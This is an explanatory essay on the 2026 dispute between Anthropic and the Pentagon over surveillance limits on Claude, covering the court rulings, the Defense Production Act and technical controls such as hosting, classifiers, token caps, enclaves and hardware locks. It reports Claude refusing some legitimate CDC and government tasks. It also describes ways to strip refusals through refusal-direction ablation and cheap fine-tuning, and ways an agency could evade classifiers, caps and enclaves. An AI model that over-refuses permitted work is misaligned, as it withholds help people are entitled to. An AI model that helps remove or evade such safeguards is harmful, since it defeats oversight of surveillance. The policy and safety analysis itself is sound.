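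In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and that the Pentagon could not do without it.

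Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. One defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and no administration had previously used it against an American company.

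### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also noted that, a day after the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating a new contract with Amodei had written, "I think we are very close here."

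In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

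On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. For now, Claude is excluded from the Pentagon's systems, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban on its use by other agencies.

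Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or force a company to help. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The litigation is about how severely the government may punish a company for refusing, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access or control Claude once the Pentagon had it, which made sabotage implausible. The appeals court worried about restrictions that operate inside the model. A provider able to shut down its model when an agency misuses it would have a stronger limit on surveillance, but would find it harder to argue that it poses no risk to military operations.

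### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that its force depends on what the government demands. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.)

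- Priority access puts the government at the front of the queue for the product that everyone else gets. Officials use this power regularly, and its legal basis is firm.
- A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is harder to judge. The government would say it wants the same model on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of its product, and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the wording arguably favours the government.
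- A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safeguards looks more like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. It might also violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects.

The nearest precedent for compelled retraining is the FBI's effort to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. The government would therefore have a better case against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

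Disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. He also points out that a credible threat might be enough. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court has ruled on these questions. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so using it after that would require a renewal.

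His analysis suggests that restrictions written only into a contract are the easiest for the government to remove by law. If the provider trains a restriction into the model and keeps the weights, the government has to demand retraining, which is its weakest legal claim.

### Who holds the weights

Claude Gov ran in places such as classified cloud systems that defence contractors operate without an internet connection. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A built-in monitor scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The District Court called the ban on mass surveillance "a purely contractual limit". If an agency had given Claude Gov a million Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

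A provider that hosts the model itself can inspect requests, filter them and end the service. The government can avoid these controls by making delivery of the weights a condition of the contract, or by ordering the provider to hand them over.

OpenAI chose hosting for its own Pentagon agreement, which it reached on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud and that the company controls their safeguards, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI does not supply a version with "guardrails off", and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks it.

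The first published contract language prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it seemed to permit monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March OpenAI announced a stronger clause that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data it has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

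OpenAI says it is confident that its models cannot be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Hosting the models in the cloud supports the claim about weapons better than the claim about surveillance. A drone may need a model on board because it can lose its connection, but an agency can sort through messages in a data centre. The surveillance ban therefore depends on the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

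In an internal memo from 27 February that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the company's messaging about the deal "straight up lies". His judgment should be discounted somewhat because he runs a competitor and wrote the memo before the stronger clause was added. Techdirt argued that the debate over contract wording obscured a larger problem, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on particular military operations.

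The classifiers can recognise a request to find everyone planning to attend a march, but they can't check whether those people are Americans or whether a judge has approved the search. An agency could also split the work into translation, summary and ranking tasks, none of which looks unusual in an intelligence office. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice the pattern, but secrecy laws would prevent them from telling the public.

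### Refusals inside the model

A provider can train a model to refuse surveillance tasks, and this training stays in the weights wherever they are deployed. The refusals work best against casual users. An official can tell the model that a court has approved the search, and the model cannot verify that.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in the numbers each model computes internally. When they blocked it, the models mostly stopped refusing. Further training, or fine-tuning, can also remove refusals, even without direct access to the weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. A provider that hosts its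 model for an agency should therefore not let the agency retrain it unsupervised.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. A model that refuses to discuss intercepted messages would hinder an analyst who is investigating a real plot and has a warrant for every message.

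### Limits on volume and scope

The provider can cap how much text an agency may process. If each person writes 1,500 tokens a day, a daily cap of 100 million tokens would cover about 67,000 people. The agency couldn't read everything a million people write, but it could first use a keyword search to select one message in 20, which would reduce the total to 75 million tokens and fit under the cap.

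A usage cap low enough to prevent mass surveillance might also prevent a government agency from translating captured documents or checking its own software for flaws. The provider could instead limit how many people's records the agency may examine, but it would then have to recognise which person each record belongs to. The agency could evade this limit by replacing names with numbers or dividing the job among several contractors with separate accounts.

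Token caps limit the scale of surveillance as long as the provider hosts the model and the government doesn't order the provider to raise the cap. They don't protect a journalist or opposition politician whom an agency has already chosen to watch, because processing one person's messages takes very few tokens.

### Attested rules and hardware locks

Governments have good reasons not to show a company their secret prompts. In principle, a provider could deliver the model and still enforce restrictions without seeing the prompts:

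1. The provider encrypts the weights and delivers them to the government's data centre.
2. The government loads them into an enclave along with a program that enforces agreed rules. One rule might require a court's digital signature for each person whose messages the model reads.
3. The enclave sends an attestation to whoever holds the key to the weights. This could be the provider, or an independent body that both sides trust.
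4. If the attestation matches the agreed software, the key holder releases the key. The enclave then processes only requests that satisfy the rules.

The software can check a court's signature but not whether the court was right to sign. A court might also approve a whole surveillance programme, much as a special court approved the general rules for Section 702. A more serious problem is that the government controls the building where the model runs. Researchers have extracted secret keys from enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a government that obtained the weights this way could run them without the rules.

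With a hardware lock, the machine stops running the model unless it receives a new licence, say every month. If the provider discovers misuse, it can let the licence expire. But the government could extract the weights before it expires, or order the provider to keep issuing licences.

A lock could also stop the model in the middle of a military operation, which is the danger that worried the appeals court. An agency will reasonably refuse to depend on such a model in combat. It has less reason to object to a lock on a system that searches domestic records, where a day's interruption is unlikely to get anyone killed. A provider that wants a lock would do better to offer it only for that kind of work, and to let a court or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) hold the licence.

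### When privacy protects the agency

An enclave that hides users' prompts from the provider would also hide intercepted messages that a police force sent to the model. Anthropic's system for customer-held logs would send any warning to the police force, because it is the customer. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn the category and severity of an alert, but this would help only if surveillance were one of the categories.

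The provider could still notice the volume, because 1.5 billion tokens a day is roughly 6 gigabytes of text. If it limited each account to a million tokens a day, an agency would need 1,500 accounts. Anonymous access tokens make the volume easier to hide, since the provider can't tell which requests come from the same buyer. A service that offers them should limit how many each customer can obtain and look for organisations that buy in bulk.

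Providers don't have to give government agencies the same privacy they give individuals. A person asking about an illness has a strong claim to keep the question from the state, but a police force searching other people's messages should be subject to oversight. A provider could serve governments through a separate system that keeps a tamper-evident record a court or an inspector general can read.

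A record of how an agency uses the model would attract spies, as the phone companies' wiretap systems did. It should leave out the messages and store only the instructions given to the model, the number of people searched and the legal authority for each search. An overseer could then see if an agency with 40 warrants had searched 200,000 people. An agency that ran the model on its own machines could avoid keeping the record unless the law required one.

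### Another supplier or an open model

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In February, Rozenshtein noted reports that other leading AI companies had accepted the Pentagon's conditions for unclassified uses, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified uses too.

An agency may not need a supplier, because anyone can download an openly published model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion calculations for each token it reads. An Nvidia H100 GPU sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second would read 25,000 tokens a second, and a million people's messages come to about 17,000. A single GPU could therefore keep up if the messages arrived evenly, although the agency would want a few more for busy hours and for writing reports. At the $3 an hour rental price assumed earlier, each GPU would cost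 $72 a day.

A small open model would be good enough to flag messages about a protest. It would probably be worse than the best models at piecing together a person's life from scattered records, so a refusal by the companies that make those models would still limit what an agency could do. A refusal would also cause delay, since Anthropic's security clearance for classified work took 18 months and the government allowed itself six months to remove Claude. The publicity from a refusal may matter more than either effect, because few people outside the Pentagon would have read its AI contracts if Anthropic had quietly signed.

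A provider cannot make mass surveillance infeasible for a government that is willing to run an open model. It can at most block surveillance use of its own model, and only if it still hosts the weights.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and that a company allowed to veto surveillance could later veto a justified military operation. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said, according to MeriTalk, that operational control belongs to them, "not a tech company". A commander does face real uncertainty when a supplier reserves the right to interpret its own restrictions in an emergency.

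This argument justifies the Pentagon in choosing another supplier, but it does much less to justify forcing a company to help or ruining its other business for refusing. Even some of the government's supporters accept part of this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that disagreed with Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) says that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

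A company's right to decline is still a poor way to set limits for a whole country. Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans, and a new chief executive or a bad financial year could end it. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules and that the dispute arose because it hasn't. A statute could require a court order before any agency runs a model over large numbers of Americans' records, including records it has bought. It would apply no matter which supplier the agency used, and would also cover open models run on the agency's own machines, which no provider can control.

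A legislature can also authorise mass surveillance or require companies to assist with it. A provider that had kept its weights could then still refuse, and the government would have to penalise it openly or settle for another model.
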